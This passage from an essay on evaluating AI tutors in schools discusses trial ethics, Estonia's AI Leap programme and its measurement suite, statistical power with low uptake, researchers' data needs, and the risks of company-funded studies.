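A trial that randomly assigns people to use AI or go without it could harm the first group's learning or deprive the second of a useful aid. Random assignment is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether AI helps or harms learning, and the mixed results of the short trials suggest that this is still the case for most skills.

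Participants in a work trial also need protection from their employer. People who write their own drafts will probably be slower, so the insurer should adjust their targets. Managers should never see anyone's test scores. A separate committee should review the results each year and stop the trial if one group is doing much worse. Three years of covert political argument would be very hard to justify, so a long study of beliefs should compare assistants that people have agreed to use.

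Giving everyone a new tool at once exposes them to unknown effects, as an experiment would, and makes those effects much harder to measure. Some people still object to experimenting at all. An article by the e-Governance Academy on Estonia's national school programme presents AI in schools as an intervention instead of an experiment, and calls this the only responsible path. But if a country can't introduce the tool everywhere at once, drawing lots for the order is fair and takes little extra work.

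### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia has the most ambitious study under way. Its AI Leap programme (*TI-Hüpe*) gives upper secondary schools a version of ChatGPT that asks students questions before helping them. Teachers got AI accounts and training from August 2025, and students got the app in late January 2026, according to Apolitical, a website for public servants. The first year had a budget of €4 million, half from the education ministry and half from private partners.

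OpenAI, the University of Tartu and Stanford University are studying its effects with a set of tools called the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes five parts:

- instructions that change how the model teaches
- classifiers that find moments of learning in chats
- graders that rate those moments
- graders that track changes in the same student's chats over time
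- standard tests of abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory, which students take in ChatGPT before, during and after having access

Schools can add exam results.

The parts based on chats could show how students' habits change, such as whether they give up sooner on a hard problem. But they can't measure what a student does without AI, and they can't track anyone who stops using the app. A student might also look more thoughtful only because she has learned which messages get useful replies. The standard tests are better evidence of ability, as long as someone makes sure students don't use a second chatbot to answer them.

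The design of the trial is less clear. In October 2025 the Tartu scientist Jaan Aru told a committee of the Estonian Academy of Sciences that the ideal study would randomly assign schools to use the app or go without, but that this was impossible for political and ethical reasons. He proposed instead to track learning over the school year and analyse students' chats, according to the minutes, Eesti Teaduste Akadeemia's *tehisaru ja aju komisjoni koosoleku protokoll nr 3/2025* (2025). By March 2026 OpenAI was reporting a randomised controlled trial, which its *The Future Starts in This Room* describes as lasting 12 months and involving roughly 20,000 students.

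Both accounts can be true if the study randomizes something else, such as which version of the app a student gets. Neither OpenAI nor Apolitical explains what is randomized, though the meaning of any result depends on it. Comparing two versions could show which is better for learning, but not whether students would be better off without either.

Low use of the app would also make a small effect harder to detect. According to slides by the programme's head, Ivo Visak, TI-Hüpe (2026), the study has more than 9,000 students. The slides also show that 19,674 students had been invited to use the app by May 2026, but only 5,705 (29%) used it that month. If 9,000 students were randomly assigned individually to two equal groups, with a baseline correlation of 0.8, the trial could detect an average difference of about 0.035 SD. If only 29% of students used the app, the effect on those users would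 have to be about 0.12 SD to be detected. The effect would have to be even larger if whole schools were randomly assigned.

Many students already had another chatbot. Visak cites research from 2024 that found about 90% of Estonian high school students used language models every month. Some of the 182 who answered a survey in spring 2026 complained that the app asked too many questions and that ordinary ChatGPT was better. The trial may therefore show what happens when some students swap a chatbot that gives answers for one that asks questions. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show what years of AI use do to people.

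The outcomes that OpenAI and Apolitical list include motivation, persistence and self-regulation, but not values. When the University of Tartu's ethics centre assessed the programme's risks for AI Leap, it identified 12, including "value drift", in which an app controlled by a foreign company conveys values that conflict with Estonia's. A short questionnaire about values before and after would cost little to add.

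The partners had published no results on learning by November 2026. A Korean summary of OpenAI's report on its work with governments, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), notes that the report contains none. According to Visak's slides, interim results are due during the 2026/27 school year and the full study in 2027/28.

The programme may get another chance to run a stronger trial. Its chief operations officer told an Irish parliamentary committee that it is waiting for an impact study before approaching primary schools, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*. If those schools join, Estonia could choose at random which ones start first. Younger pupils may also have used AI less, so the trial would come closer to comparing AI use with no AI use.

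### What researchers need from AI companies

Only AI companies have a full record of how people use their chatbots. Researchers need to link that record to each person's test scores, with the participants' permission. They need at least the date and length of every session and the model that answered. Bartos and colleagues will receive counts of logins, messages and time spent, but not the chats themselves. This protects pupils' privacy, but the researchers won't be able to tell whether a pupil asked for hints or answers. As a compromise, the company could run the researchers' classifier on its own computers and send them a label for each chat instead of the text.

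The researchers need to agree on how records will be kept before the trial starts, because companies delete data. According to the Estonian minutes, AI Leap's records could disappear before anyone saves them, and privacy rules may prevent a third party from storing them. Researchers also need to assign versions of the assistant themselves and get notice before an update. Even then, one company's records won't show whether a participant also uses a rival's chatbot at home, so the researchers still have to ask.

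A trial can be informative even if a company is involved, because random assignment makes the groups comparable whoever pays for it. But the company can still choose a weak comparison, measure what its product is good at, end the study early, or publish only favorable results. In Bartos and colleagues' trial, the tool's developer, Scio Research, runs the experiment and helped create some of the measures. Registering the main outcomes and analyses in advance makes them harder to change later, but the treatment is still atypical because the developer trains and monitors the teachers more closely than it would in ordinary use.

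OpenAI's account of an earlier trial is a good example of what to look for, because it gives the favorable result more emphasis and less scrutiny. The trial randomly assigned more than 300 college students to prepare for two exams with ChatGPT's study mode or with ordinary online resources. Students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience. OpenAI reports both results as intention-to-treat effects, but its introduction mentions only "promising gains in student performance". It also suggests that technical problems may explain the weaker result, without checking whether similar accidents contributed to the stronger one.

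Outside researchers can also have ties to companies. Susanna Loeb directs the Stanford group that helped develop OpenAI's measurement suite, and she co-wrote Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review of 52 causal studies. That doesn't make the review biased, but someone without such ties should check the main findings too.

A company-backed trial is most trustworthy when independent researchers control the random assignment, hold the test scores and can publish without permission. According to the Korean summary, OpenAI itself advises governments to arrange independent evaluations that a supplier can't veto. The Estonian partners could follow this advice by giving an outside team the assignment records, test scores and a written analysis plan before anyone has seen the results.
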